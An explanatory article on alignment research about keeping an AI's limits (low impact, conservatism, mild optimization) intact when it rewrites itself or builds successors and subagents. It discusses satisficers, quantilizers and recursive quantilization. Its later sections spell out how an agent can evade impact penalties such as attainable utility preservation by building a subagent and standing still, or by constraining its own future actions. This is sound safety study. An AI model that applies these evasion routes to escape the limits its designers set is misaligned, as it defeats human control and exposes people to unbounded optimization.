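# Keeping an AI's limits in place when it modifies itself or builds other AIs

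## Why a limited AI might build an unlimited one

In AI safety research, a limit is a property that makes an AI do its job without changing much else, straying far from familiar methods, or trying to perfect the result. Researchers have proposed building such limits into the first highly capable AIs because nobody knows how to specify human values completely and correctly, and a limited AI should do less harm if its goals are slightly wrong. But AI systems are software, and a capable AI can write software, so an AI that keeps to its limits in everything it does directly might still rewrite itself without them or build another AI that lacks them.

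The best-known version of the proposal appeared around 2016 on Arbital, an explanatory website. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote most of its entries on AI alignment. In *AI alignment*, Yudkowsky (2015) used the term for research on how to develop advanced machine intelligences so that running them turns out well. He began that entry in March 2015 and was still revising related ones in February 2017. The entries contain open problems, informal arguments and thought experiments, but no research results.

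### The pink cars

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, built the problem around the order "Just paint all cars pink." The hard part is getting an AI to do "just" that. It might paint everything in sight to be sure of covering every object that could count as a car, or use self-replicating nanomachines that keep copying themselves after the last car is painted. It might also fill its future light cone (all the space its actions could ever reach) with tiny pink cars.

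In those failures the AI itself overdoes the job. Yudkowsky also ruled out a plan in which it builds a second AI, which paints the cars and then goes on to paint the galaxies. The first AI has done something small and finite by writing a program and running it, and it may well have stopped once the cars were pink. The abort button he required raises the same issue, because pressing it must also switch off any nanomachines the AI has already released. He also wanted the AI to have no desire to improve itself or gather resources beyond what the painting needs, and to ask its users before developing any new technology.

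Yudkowsky used the term Task AGI (artificial general intelligence) for a system that could safely take this order. A Task AGI is a highly capable, general AI that carries out bounded tasks for its users and has no open-ended goals of its own. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had called such a system a genie and contrasted it with a sovereign, which pursues long-term goals on its own judgment. Arbital's *Strategic AGI typology* lists this autonomous kind as the hardest class of friendly AI to build.

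Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* gives several reasons why a genie might be easier to build than a sovereign. A genie can ask its users questions before and during a task, and the task eventually ends. It needs only enough power for that task, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself without limit. Describing a safe cure for cancer is hard, but it may be simpler than describing everything that matters to people. Yudkowsky thought these advantages might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult," though whoever gives the genie orders would face constant temptation.

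In the discussion below the entry, he said it was more likely than not that a sovereign is much harder to build than a Task AGI. But he also gave some probability to nearly all the difficulty lying in problems such as getting an AI to keep its properties when it changes itself. In that case, confining the AI to tasks would make it hardly any easier to build, because a Task AGI faces that difficulty too.

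### What makes a task bounded

A goal counts as a task, in this vocabulary, if an AI can satisfy it as fully as possible by working on a bounded region, for a limited time, with limited effort. Plenty of goals that sound bounded fail the test. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* borrows the enchanted broomstick from Disney's version of *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, whose job is to fill a cauldron, and adds a deadline of one o'clock. Give the broomstick a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes, as follows:

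U = 1 if the cauldron is at least 90 percent full by one o'clock, and U = 0 otherwise.

Suppose a broomstick has to fill one cauldron by a deadline, and a few buckets of water are enough for the top score. If it maximizes *expected* utility, it ranks its plans by the probability that the cauldron will be full. That probability never reaches exactly 1, because the broomstick's camera might be faulty or its memory corrupt. Another bucket always raises the probability slightly, so for every plan there is a more laborious one that is slightly better, and the broomstick keeps adding water until the workshop floods.

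Fixing the top-level goal is not enough, because an AI consists of many processes, each with its own goal. Yudkowsky's example is a routine designed to use memory as efficiently as possible. That goal has no stopping point, so a powerful enough version of the routine could always find a use for more effort. In *Limited AGI*, Yudkowsky therefore asked that the AI want or try to do only a bounded amount at every level of its internal organization.

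### Three limits

Low impact means doing the task while changing as little else in the world as possible. A low-impact AI told to fill a cauldron would not use a self-replicating robot that goes on to flood the neighborhood, even if nobody had told it that floods are bad. The idea is attractive because "large effect" might be a simpler notion for a machine to learn or a programmer to write down than a list of bad effects, which is long, depends on human values and is easy to leave gaps in.

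Conservatism means staying close to approved examples, both in what counts as the goal and in how the AI reaches it. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* gives the example of an AI that is shown five good burritos and five objects that are not burritos. If the AI learns the simplest rule separating them, it has no reason to add "and not poisonous" unless one of the bad examples contained poison. A conservative AI looks for a simple rule that also admits as few things as possible, so it makes a sixth burrito much like the first five. It also prefers to make the burrito in the usual way, by buying ingredients and cooking them, rather than assembling it with nanomachines. If only an unusual method will work, it can flag that step for a user to check.

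Under mild optimization, the AI does the task well enough and then stops, without searching for ever better solutions. For example, an AI asked to paint one car stops once that car is adequately painted.

Arbital's *Mild optimization* explains why a designer would want both mild optimization and low impact. An AI with only an impact limit still tries as hard as it can to push its impact toward zero, and a search that hard will find any flaw in the definition of impact. For example, it might freeze everything within reach so that nothing changes. A mild optimizer gets its impact fairly low and then stops, so it is less likely to exploit flaws in a definition that is probably imperfect. But without an impact limit, a mild optimizer might choose an easy plan that happens to destroy the galaxy.

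### How an AI comes to lose a limit

An AI can end up without its limits even if removing them is not one of its goals. More capability helps with almost any goal, a tendency that researchers call instrumental convergence, and Yudkowsky expected the resulting pressure to gain capability to appear throughout such a system. Trying to save effort can have the same effect. Yudkowsky observed that a clever enough person who wants to avoid work will eventually build an AGI to do it, because that is easier and takes only a bounded amount of effort. If mildness is measured naively, by the first AI's effort alone, building an unrestrained AI could be the mildest plan available. A sound definition of mildness therefore has to count the second AI's optimization too.

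Arbital's *Low impact* mentions three ways a limited AI might produce an unlimited one: it can modify itself, create a successor or create a subagent. An AI that modifies itself edits its own code, and the edit may remove the limit. An AI can also design a replacement from scratch and hand over to it, and the limit is lost if the AI never copied it across. The AI that results in either case can be called a successor. A subagent is a separate agent that the AI builds or starts running while the original AI continues to exist.

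These routes call for different precautions. Write-protecting an AI's code stops it from editing itself but doesn't stop it from writing programs elsewhere. Subagents are also hard to detect by inspecting the original AI, because it keeps its limit. Engineers would find nothing wrong with it, even if it had built an unlimited AI that was running on another machine. It is also hard to say where a tool ends and a subagent begins. Even a thermostat pushes one part of the world toward a chosen temperature, and Yudkowsky worried that many devices between a thermostat and a full agent could add optimizing power without anyone having built "another AI."

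However, an AI that doubts its own engineering has a reason to limit the AIs it builds. Yudkowsky suggested in his notes on limited AGI that limits seem like a precaution an agent would want to put into a subagent whose goals it did not fully trust. But this protects people only if the AI's idea of a subagent gone wrong roughly matches theirs.

### Reflective consistency and reflective stability

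An agent is reflectively consistent if it is willing to build a successor that decides in the same way, though it may also be willing to build successors that decide differently. It is reflectively stable with respect to a property if it is willing to build *only* successors that share that property.

The standard example in Arbital's *Reflective stability* is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that values only the number of paperclips. When choosing a successor, it picks the one it expects to lead to the most paperclips. A successor that valued staples would make staples, so the paperclip maximizer builds another paperclip maximizer. A satisficer accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a set threshold. It is consistent but not stable, because it will approve another satisficer but may equally approve a maximizer, an agent that always picks the option with the highest expected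 utility.

Yudkowsky made the same point about values in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, using a human example. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he can foresee what he would do after taking it and he judges that future by his current values. This kind of stability doesn't guarantee that the values are good, since a paperclip maximizer would keep its goal just as firmly. A designer of limited AIs needs the limits to be among the things the AI preserves in this way.

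An AI that wants the right successor may also be unable to recognize one. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied an idealized agent that acts only when it can prove, in some formal system T, that the action serves its goal. Suppose this agent considers building a successor that follows the same rule with the same T. It cannot check every future action of the successor in advance, so it has to argue in general terms that the successor will act only on what it has proved in T, that whatever T proves is true, and that the successor's actions will therefore serve the goal. The agent cannot prove the second step. By Löb's theorem, a 1955 result closely related to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, such a system can prove "if T proves S, then S" only for statements S that it can already prove. The agent therefore cannot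 approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does. It can approve one that uses a weaker system, but that successor can approve only one with a still weaker system, so the system weakens with each generation. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found partial ways around the obstacle but no fully satisfying one.

Existing AI systems do not choose their actions by formal proof, so the theorem does not bind them directly. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an alignment researcher, has complained that people in the field took reflective stability to be about guarantees and overlooked a different problem. Benson-Tilsen argues that a highly capable mind must have some source of new knowledge, that gaining such knowledge changes the mind deeply, and that a great deal of deep change exposes everything in the mind to strong pressure from whatever goals are at work. If that is right, an AI could gradually lose a limit as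 it learns, without ever deciding to drop it.

### Limits in values and limits in search

The *Low impact* entry also distinguishes between writing a limit into what the AI values and writing it into how the AI searches for plans. This distinction is relevant to all three limits.

Take values first. Suppose an AI gives each plan π the score

E[U | π] − λ · E[I | π],

where U measures how well the task goes, I measures the impact on everything else, λ sets how heavily impact counts, and E[ · | π] is the average the AI expects if it follows the plan. "Build another AI and set it running" is one of the plans on offer, and its score takes in everything that follows, including what the other AI does. If the other AI would go on to the galaxies, I is enormous and the plan loses. The designer did not have to write a special rule about successors. This is Gandhi's reasoning again, with impact in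 the place of killing.

Now suppose that the AI values only the pink cars, but its search is limited: it looks at only a hundred plans and picks the best. One of the hundred might be "write a program that looks at a billion plans and carries out the best." That plan would probably do very well at getting cars painted, so the AI picks it. This doesn't break the limit, which restricts how many plans the AI itself looks at but not what the chosen plan can do.

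Yudkowsky expected that if low impact were part of an AI's utility function, it would carry over to the AI's successors and subagents without obvious problems. He made one exception, for a puzzle from the researcher Stuart Armstrong in which two AIs each count their own impact as zero because the other would have done the same work anyway. He still thought stability should be checked, and that checking would matter far more if low impact came from the AI's style of optimizing.

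Low impact, as people usually propose it, is part of an AI's values, while mild optimization is, almost by definition, part of how it searches for plans. Conservatism belongs partly to both. A narrow idea of what counts as a burrito is part of the goal, but a preference for familiar methods is a habit of planning, unless the designer finds a way to make the AI value those methods for their own sake.

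Yudkowsky's expectation was a hunch, and his reason for it assumes that the impact term registers what a successor or subagent does and counts it against the AI that built it. Formal impact penalties provide a test of that assumption. Trained language models are a test of whether the distinction applies to them at all, since they have no utility function that anyone can read off. If the hunch is right, mild optimization should be the hardest of the three limits to keep in place.

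## Mild optimization and conservatism: satisficers, quantilizers and conservative plans

The broomstick flooded the workshop even though its score had a maximum, because each extra bucket made it slightly more likely that the cauldron was full. Capping the score therefore does not make an agent mild, and a designer has to change the rule it uses to choose actions.

### Satisficers

The simplest change is to add a threshold, so that the broomstick accepts any plan π for which E[U | π] ≥ 0.95, meaning any plan with at least a 95 percent chance of filling the cauldron. It can then find such a plan, carry it out and stop. Arbital counts this as a genuine task.

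But suppose the broomstick is considering two plans. One is to fetch water from the well, which has a 96 percent chance of success. The other is to build a maximizer to fill the cauldron, which has a 99.99 percent chance. Both plans pass, and nothing in the rule favors the well, so the choice depends on which plan the search reaches first or how the broomstick breaks ties.

The threshold also lets through needlessly bad plans. Arbital's *Other-izing* points out that a satisficer with a plan worth 0.98 could mix in a small chance of a worthless plan and still pass. If the threshold were 0.95, the satisficer could follow the good plan about 97 percent of the time and do nothing the other 3 percent.

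Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) makes a stronger claim, which is that a satisficer able to rewrite itself has an easy way to meet its goal by becoming a maximizer. A maximizer always takes the decision with the highest expected utility, and a satisficer sometimes doesn't. So, for an otherwise identical agent A,

E[U | A maximizes U] ≥ E[U | A satisfices U].

Rewriting itself is easier for a satisficer than following its own strategy if that strategy is complicated and the rewrite is simple. Armstrong concluded that people should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers unless programmers can ban every variant of this rewrite.

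The inequality shows that a satisficer would find becoming a maximizer acceptable, but not that it would prefer to become one. Commenters asked why an agent already above its threshold would bother. One of them, BruceyB, gave an example of a satisficer that has to become a maximizer to meet its threshold. The satisficer, Sally, needs an expected 9 paperclips and goes on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down, 10. Sally knows that as a satisficer she would take the 9, so before the toss she expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is too few. A maximizer would hold out for the 10 and expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9, which is just enough.

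Another reader objected that the whole result came from Armstrong's definition. The reader argued that if the utility function itself stops rising at nine paperclips, the agent is indifferent between staying as it is and becoming a maximizer. Armstrong answered that such an agent is already a maximizer with a bounded utility function, like the broomstick, and that the rest of the dispute was about words. He also considered requiring the agent to keep its expected utility above the threshold from then on, but he thought it would blind itself or switch itself off so that it could never receive bad news.

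A third commenter thought the real problem was that building a maximizing "minion" is often a simple way to satisfice, and the minion may keep maximizing after the satisficer's threshold is met. This argument requires only that building the minion meets the threshold. It doesn't depend on what satisficers want, so the dispute over definitions doesn't affect it.

In *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* (2017), Armstrong denied that satisficers are even reflectively consistent, whereas Yudkowsky held that they are consistent but not stable. The disagreement mostly disappears once the situation is specified. A satisficer can approve a satisficing successor that it expects to reach the threshold, and Yudkowsky's claim requires only that. In Sally's position, a satisficing successor would fall short, so she cannot approve her own way of deciding. Both agreed that satisficers are not stable,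 and a designer of limited AIs needs stability.

In his 2017 post, Armstrong also proposed a design that does not turn straight into a maximizer, the doubly bounded satisficer. It tries to keep expected utility between a lower and an upper bound, so it rejects a successor that would push expected utility above the upper bound. In one of his examples, the agent sees two random numbers between 0 and 1 and takes one as its utility. Choosing blindly gives an average of 1/2, and always taking the larger gives 2/3. The agent can therefore choose blindly if its bounds are close around 1/2, but has to maximize if they are close around 2/3.

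For the cauldron, bounds of 0.95 and 0.97 would rule out simply building the 99.99 percent maximizer, but not building it and then switching it on with 96 percent probability, because that plan has an expected utility of about 0.96. Armstrong described the design as odd and not directly useful.

SatisfIA's *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* (2024) describes a related but more developed approach. Users give the agent an "aspiration," a constraint such as a target for the expected value of some measure, and the agent looks for actions that keep the target within reach. Many plans usually meet the constraint, so the agent can choose among them by general safety criteria, such as how novel a plan is or how much it could change the world. The team wants programmers to write the decision rule by hand, so that a maximizer cannot emerge from training. A hand-written rule still doesn't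 stop the agent from getting another system to maximize. The team acknowledged this in a footnote but said that a rule against causing other agents to maximize was outside the project's scope for the time being.

Yudkowsky called the search for a better rule the "other-izer" problem. He had also considered the meliorizer, which keeps its current policy until it finds one with higher expected utility. A meliorizer can approve another meliorizer, but a maximizer may have higher expected utility still, in which case the meliorizer switches to it. He wanted a rule that was at least reflectively consistent, preferably reflectively stable, and that worked for an agent unable to evaluate every possible action. Ideally, the rule would also have an adjustable setting for how hard the agent tries.

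### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) designed the quantilizer, which MIRI announced in *New paper* (2015). It starts from a base distribution γ, which gives each plan's probability under ordinary behavior, such as how likely a person is to choose it. The quantilizer ranks the plans by expected utility and keeps them from the best down until their base probabilities add up to a fraction q. It then picks one of the kept plans at random, weighted by base probability.

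Because the plans it keeps have a total base probability of q, dividing each probability by q makes them add up to 1. If Q(π) is the probability that the quantilizer picks plan π, then

Q(π) ≤ γ(π) / q.

A quantilizer makes no plan more than 1/q times as likely as it was under ordinary behavior, γ. Its expected harm, measured by any cost function that is never negative, is therefore at most 1/q times that of drawing plans from γ. Taylor also showed that quantilizing is optimal among strategies that meet this bound.

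If q is 1 percent and the base probability of building a maximizer is one in a million, the quantilizer will build one with a probability of at most one in 10,000, however well that plan scores. The harm counted against the plan can include everything the maximizer goes on to do, so the guarantee also covers the successor's actions. An AI that picks the best of a hundred plans has no such guarantee unless it draws those plans from a safe distribution.

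The cap gives much less protection against plans that are only fairly unusual. If building a maximizer has a base probability of 1 percent and ranks above every other plan, it fills the whole top slice and the quantilizer builds one every time. A comment below *Explained simply*, an introduction to quantilizers, describes a simpler version that draws N plans from γ and carries out the best one. With N = 100, that agent would build the maximizer about 63 percent of the time, which is the chance of drawing that plan at least once.

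Making choices one after another weakens the cap further. Suppose that building a maximizer takes three steps and that each has a base probability of 1 percent once the previous one is done. The whole plan then has a base probability of one in a million. A quantilizer that chooses the whole plan at once carries it out with a probability of at most one in 10,000, which is 100 times the base probability. But if it quantilizes afresh at each step, and the next step of the plan always ranks highest, it takes all three with certainty, which is a million times the base probability. Choosing whole plans at once avoids this, but SatisfIA notes that the number of possible policies grows exponentially with the number of situations, so the calculation soon becomes unmanageable.

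The cap also limits how likely a quantilizer is to choose good plans. Arbital raises the worry that a quantilizer will tend not to achieve good long-run outcomes if they are very improbable under ordinary behavior.

Yudkowsky nevertheless saw progress here, because a quantilizer is not "just as happy" to rewrite itself into a maximizer. MIRI gave the condition for this, which is that delegating to a maximizer must be bizarre under the base distribution. But a plan to build a maximizer will tend to rank near the top, since a maximizer is very good at getting U. By the strict definition, a quantilizer is therefore not reflectively stable, because it may build a maximizer whenever that plan has some base probability and ranks high enough. Its advantage over a satisficer is that the probability of building one has a ceiling, though how low that ceiling is depends on γ.

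### Where the base distribution comes from

Nobody knows how to write down a safe base distribution for a very capable AI. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, proposed in 2018 that the AI learn one. Learning it requires searching through possible distributions, and that search can go wrong, so Demski would quantilize it too. Quantilizing the search requires another base distribution, and so on up the levels. He called the idea recursive quantilization.

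Demski's *Recursive Quantilizers II* (2020) describes a version of the process that amounts to a line of successors. People supply an initial distribution over question-answering systems and an initial way of scoring them, and a quantilizer uses both to select systems. The process then draws two of the selected systems, asks one for a new scoring rule and the other for a new safe distribution, and quantilizes again. It repeats this until another round changes nothing.

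Demski doubted that the safety guarantee would survive over repeated rounds. If the base distribution has a probability c of producing a catastrophe, one round raises it to at most c/q. With c at one in a million and q at 1 percent, the bound is one in 10,000 after the first round, one in 100 after the second and 1 after the third, which guarantees nothing. Later systems might get so much better at spotting catastrophes that the added risks stay small, but he did not see how to show that they would. A bad scoring rule in one round could also produce a bad system, which would then supply the scoring rule for the next round, with nothing to correct the error.

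In the discussion, Demski suggested sampling only systems close to the current one and stopping when no safe improvement turns up. He also saw that this could fail, because a new system might differ from its parent just enough to prefer a successor with the opposite values. Comparing the new system with its parent would show only a small difference, and the disaster would come a generation later.

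A quantilizer also has a reason to stop quantilizing. Alex Appel's *Infrafunctions and robust optimization* (2023) starts from the fact that, for an agent with a single utility function, a random mixture of plans is optimal only if every plan in the mixture is optimal. A quantilizer mixes the best plan with slightly worse ones, so it would do better by its own utility function if it rewrote itself to always choose the best plan.

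Appel's solution is to change what the agent values. Instead of trusting U, the agent considers every utility function V that satisfies

E_γ[ |U − V| ] ≤ ε,

where the average runs over plans drawn from γ. It then picks the mixture of plans that does best under the worst such V. In effect it assumes that its utility function is wrong by an unknown amount, which is small on average over ordinary plans but could be enormous for rare ones. With ε = 0.001, U might overrate a plan with a base probability of 10 percent by at most 0.01, but it might overrate a one-in-a-million plan by 1,000. Committing to one rare plan looks terrible on this view, and spreading the choice over the top slice of γ is the best response. Taylor and another researcher, Vanessa Kosoy, had already worked out this connection with quantilizing.

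Appel proved that an agent with such values, if it updates them in the right way, never expects to do better by rewriting itself to pursue something else. The agent has a reason to preserve its mildness because the mildness is now part of its values instead of its search. But the updating rule is awkward, because the agent's values after each event depend on what it would have done if events had gone differently.

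One commenter thought this left the hard part unsolved, which is finding a γ for which the bound on the error holds. That is hard because simple descriptions of ordinary behavior don't clearly separate plans that create optimizers from plans that don't. If the bound does hold, any plan that builds a harmful optimizer must already be very rare under γ, and an ordinary quantilizer would be safe too. The commenter added that keeping one's values is a different property from never building an optimizer that lacks the safeguard.

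Another commenter imagined a γ, modeled on human behavior, that makes building a quantilizer and building a plain optimizer equally likely, and saw no reason why a quantilizer would choose to build another quantilizer. Suppose each plan has a base probability of 0.5 percent, both outrank all other plans, and building the plain optimizer ranks higher. The agent then chooses each plan half the time if q = 1 percent, but always builds the plain optimizer if q = 0.5 percent.

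An agent could instead apply its worst-case reasoning to the consequences of a plan, including whatever a subagent does. The first commenter thought this would help, but that it would unavoidably give the agent a reason to stop people from bringing about unfamiliar states of the world, because the agent assumes the worst about them.

A reply in a Forethought newsletter discussion described getting a quantilizer out of a training process as an open problem.

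### Conservative planning

Arbital presents a conservative planner's caution about unusual steps as a backup for other limits. If an AI finds a loophole in its impact measure and plans to turn all the matter it can reach into pink cars, some step in that plan, such as dismantling stars for materials, will look nothing like an approved plan.

Arbital's entry on conservatism does not discuss successors, so applying it to them is an inference. If every approved burrito was made by a cook from shop-bought ingredients, the planner should flag "write a new AI and have it make the burrito" as an unusual step, even if writing the AI would be quick and easy. Conservatism therefore blocks this shortcut, which a naive measure of effort would miss, but only if the AI treats rewriting itself as a step in the plan and not as routine maintenance.

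This protection weakens once delegating to AI agents is ordinary, because the approved examples then include plans that start other agents, and starting one more is no longer unusual. Quantilizers have the same weakness. If γ comes from people who hand work to AI agents one time in ten, then with q = 1 percent the cap on the probability of that kind of plan is 10, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1.

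A planner could still distinguish between kinds of agent. Arbital illustrates conservative learning with a learner that is told that 3, 5, 13 and 19 are examples of a concept and that 4, 14 and 28 are not. The learner might settle on "odd numbers," but "primes between 3 and 19" also fits and includes far fewer numbers. Similarly, if every agent that users had approved had an impact limit, a conservative rule for acceptable subagents might require one. The rule could then exclude unlimited agents without anyone supplying one as a bad example, just as a conservative concept of a burrito could exclude poisoned burritos without a poisoned example.

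However, the AI would have to be able to tell which agents have the limit. Yudkowsky noted that a poisonous burrito and a safe one can produce identical images, so a conservative concept has to cover the burrito itself and not its appearance. Similarly, an agent with a limit and an agent without one may have behaved identically on every job so far, and a planner that knows subagents only by their past behavior would class both as normal.

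Yudkowsky warned that strong optimization is a threat here too, because even a narrow concept may include a few dangerous instances that a powerful search could find. As a possible remedy, he considered treating an option as unusual if it is the only normal-looking one with some special property that the AI is searching for. But he expected this to cause trouble, because any event the AI plans has at least one special property, which is that the AI planned it.

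A reader of Demski's post suggested a cruder rule that is close to conservatism. The AI keeps a list of acceptable situations, follows a safe routine in any other situation, and adds to the list over time. The reader wanted each AI to pass such a property on to its successors and thought it more realistic to preserve than the whole of human values. This fails if the list allows the AI to start an agent that has no such list, as a broad entry like "delegate to another agent" would.

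## Low impact: how a subagent can escape an impact penalty

Yudkowsky expected low impact to carry over, with one exception: Armstrong's puzzle about two AIs with the same job. Both are told to paint a town's cars pink. They normally split the work, but if one fails to act, the other paints all the cars. Each measures its impact against a baseline of what would happen if it did nothing. The cars would turn pink either way, so each AI concludes that it has almost no impact, even though together they repaint every car in town.

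A single AI could create this situation for itself. In Arbital's version, the AI builds a backup in its first round of work. This need not register as extra impact, because the two AIs together take the same steps that one would have taken alone. But from the second round on, each has a backup, so each measures its own impact as close to zero. A designer could require the AI to consider later rounds when deciding whether to build a backup. But an AI that tries to keep its impact low across many tasks has reasons to meddle. It might set up a weather-control system during one job so that its later actions disturb the weather less, or influence its programmers to give it lower-impact tasks.

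### Impact penalties and their baselines

Formal proposals usually subtract a weighted impact penalty from the reward for each action, instead of from the score of a whole plan. For action a in state s, the agent receives

R₀(s, a) − λ · P(s, a),

where R₀ is the reward for the task, P is the penalty and λ is its weight.

Alex Turner, then a graduate student at Oregon State University, developed one such penalty with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) measures changes in what the agent is able to achieve, not physical changes in the world. The designer picks a set of auxiliary goals R₁, R₂ and so on, which can be random, and the penalty is

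P(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

Here ∅ means doing nothing for one step. Qᵢ(s, a) is the reward the agent could expect on goal Rᵢ if it took action a now and then pursued Rᵢ as well as it could, with later rewards counting for less. Breaking something lowers some of these values, and acquiring money or computing power raises many of them, so the penalty applies to both. In a 2021 interview, Turner told Daniel Filan he hoped an agent that stayed able to pursue many random goals would also stay able to do what people really wanted, even if nobody could specify it.

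The formula uses the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step. The inaction baseline instead compares the current state with the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. That can give an agent a reason to undo its own good work. For example, an AI that had cured cancer could bring the world back toward the baseline by killing as many people as cancer would have killed. The stepwise baseline treats the cure as part of the situation in which the next step starts.

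However, harm already under way also becomes part of the situation. Filan described an agent that opens a door on its way to a store and lets in a wind that will break a vase. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so shutting the door counts as a change and incurs a penalty. The same applies to preventing harm from a subagent that is already running.

### Standing still while the subagent works

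Armstrong worked through the consequences in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020). His agent is a robot on a grid that gets its task reward the first time any robot steps on a blue button. The only auxiliary goal gives a reward the first time any robot steps on a red button. The robot isn't trying to press the red button, which is used only to measure its power. It can also reach the parts for a second robot.

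Under the stepwise baseline, a robot that does nothing has no penalty, because both sides of the comparison are the same. It therefore only has to avoid a penalty while it builds the subagent. It first assembles the parts without legs. The quickest way to get the red button pressed is still for the robot to walk there itself, so its attainable value doesn't change. It then programs the subagent to do nothing for two turns and whatever the robot likes after that. Finally, it attaches the legs and switches the subagent on. This adds no penalty either, because an idle subagent cannot help or hinder a walk to the red button. From then on the robot does nothing, so its penalty stays at zero, and from the third turn the subagent is unrestricted.

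Armstrong also gave a version that doesn't depend on the layout of the grid. Suppose the agent can build the subagent in one action, and the subagent can see which goal the agent is pursuing. The agent programs it to take itself apart if, on the next turn, the agent starts pursuing one of the auxiliary goals. Each Qᵢ is calculated on the assumption that the agent does exactly that. In this imagined future the subagent disappears and leaves the agent where it was, so

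Qᵢ(s, build) = Qᵢ(s, ∅)

for every auxiliary goal, and the penalty is zero. In reality the agent does nothing, so the subagent survives and gets to work.

Comparing states several steps ahead only partly solves the problem, because the designer has to assume a policy that the agent will follow in the meantime. If the agent does something else, the subagent can detect this and behave well only in the imagined case. If the assumed policy is to do nothing, the real and imagined cases are identical and the subagent is never completely free. The penalty then behaves much like one with the inaction baseline.

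An earlier example in Armstrong's *Appendix* shows how much power a subagent can gain. A robot has to travel down a long corridor lined with alcoves, each holding a device that would let it teleport anywhere. The penalty keeps the robot two moves away from the nearest device, so it zigzags down the corridor. If the robot can build a subagent, it builds one and stands still, and the subagent walks straight into an alcove. Teleportation represents becoming very powerful in this example, and Armstrong had introduced the penalty to prevent it.

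### A subagent that the agent cannot command

The inaction baseline is stricter because the agent cannot clear its penalty by standing still. Suppose each turn of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, the red button gives a reward of 1, and the robot starts five steps from it. The robot's attainable value at the start is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, which it could get by heading straight for the button. One step from the button, its attainable value is 0.90. If the short route to the blue button passes one step from the red one, a robot that takes it gains 0.31 in attainable value and incurs a penalty. If λ is large enough, the robot takes a long detour instead.

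A subagent can use the short route. When it is one step from the red button, the robot's own attainable value is still 0.59, because that value is calculated from what would happen if *the robot* tried to get the button pressed. The subagent is programmed to walk past the button, and the robot is still five steps away.

The obvious fix is to also consider what the subagent could do, but this requires defining subagents in advance, which Armstrong doubted anyone could do cleanly. The robot could get a similar result by rolling a boulder at the blue button. Asking what would happen if the boulder decided to turn toward the red button makes no sense, yet the boulder's momentum determines its path just as the subagent's program determines the subagent's path.

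The robot does have to give up some control, because a subagent escapes this penalty only if its maker cannot redirect it. If the subagent would obey a shout of "go south!", the robot could get the red button pressed in one turn, and the robot's attainable value would be 0.90 again. The robot also has to fix the subagent's program early and make it hard to change, because being able to reprogram a nearly finished subagent would add to the robot's power.

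Some restrictions still apply to the subagent. It must not press the red button, because the robot could then get the auxiliary reward simply by waiting. If the short route ran over the button, the robot's attainable value would rise from 0.59 toward 1 as the subagent approached, and so would the penalty. But the subagent only has to avoid pressing the button, while the robot must also avoid being able to press it too easily. If the button launched a missile, the robot would have to stay away from the controls, but the subagent could sit at them indefinitely as long as it never fired.

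In some layouts, building a subagent is the lowest-impact way to do the job, as the penalty measures impact. If the blue button is close to the red one, the robot incurs a penalty for going there itself but not for staying at home and sending a subagent.

### Gaining power and losing power

The results so far concern penalties for gaining power. Penalties for losing power are much harder to escape. Suppose there is only one set of legs, so the robot must give its own to the subagent. It can no longer walk to the red button, so its attainable value falls to zero and it incurs a penalty. The robot can avoid the penalty by building a subagent that would go to the red button if ordered to, but then it has kept its power, as the penalty requires.

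In the general case, let V be the most reward the agent could get on an auxiliary goal, given how it has programmed the subagent. Let W be the most the agent and subagent could get if both pursued that goal. Then W ≥ V, because they could always do whatever gave the agent V. Let b be the baseline value.

- A penalty for lost power has the form max(0, b − V). Since W is at least as large as V, the pair has lost no more power than the agent has, and a low penalty for the agent means a low one for the pair.
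- A penalty for gained power has the form max(0, V − b). It can be zero while W is far above b. With the subagent next to the red button, V and b are both 0.59 but W is 0.90.

Relative reachability, a penalty developed by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, is of the first kind. It measures how easily the agent can reach each possible state of the world and penalizes the agent for making states harder to reach than they would be under the baseline. Smashing a vase incurs a penalty because no later action can restore a world with an intact vase. A subagent doesn't defeat this penalty under the inaction baseline, but it does under the stepwise baseline, where an agent that does nothing incurs no penalty of any kind.

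AUP penalizes both increases and decreases in the agent's attainable values, so the agent needs a subagent that leaves those values unchanged. Armstrong compared this to keeping little cash in your pocket while carrying a bank card. In the version with one set of legs, the subagent could stay near the red button, ready to obey an order to press it, but always take five turns to get there, so the robot's attainable value would stay at 0.59. AUP would still prevent the pair from becoming too weak, but it would fail to limit the agent's power, which was its purpose. Armstrong concluded that subagents undermine the spirit of AUP much more than that of relative reachability.

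With many auxiliary goals, the subagent has to satisfy many such conditions at once. One reader doubted that it could, because building something that will later weaken the agent should itself incur a large penalty. Armstrong replied to this kind of doubt that a very capable agent has many more options than a robot on a grid. The agent also doesn't need a penalty of zero. Almost anything useful will have some impact by this measure, so a subagent is worth building if it lowers the penalty.

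### A penalty that refers to one agent

According to Armstrong, the problem arises because the penalty depends on what this particular agent could do in the future. The agent can therefore lower the penalty by restricting its own future actions, with or without a subagent. If the robot could stop itself from turning while it walked, it could walk past the red button without ever gaining the ability to press it. In his extreme example, the original agent is sealed inside a new body that is committed to obeying it in circumstances that will never arise. The new machine is in effect the old agent with fewer restrictions, so the same flaw affects successors.

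Even copying the agent's values perfectly into the subagent would not prevent this escape. In the discussion of the teleporter example, Armstrong explained that the subagent can have *exactly* the same goal as its maker, R₀ minus the penalty, but the penalty refers to the first agent's power. The subagent keeps the first agent's attainable values steady, which is easy because the first agent is cooperating, and is otherwise free to pursue R₀.

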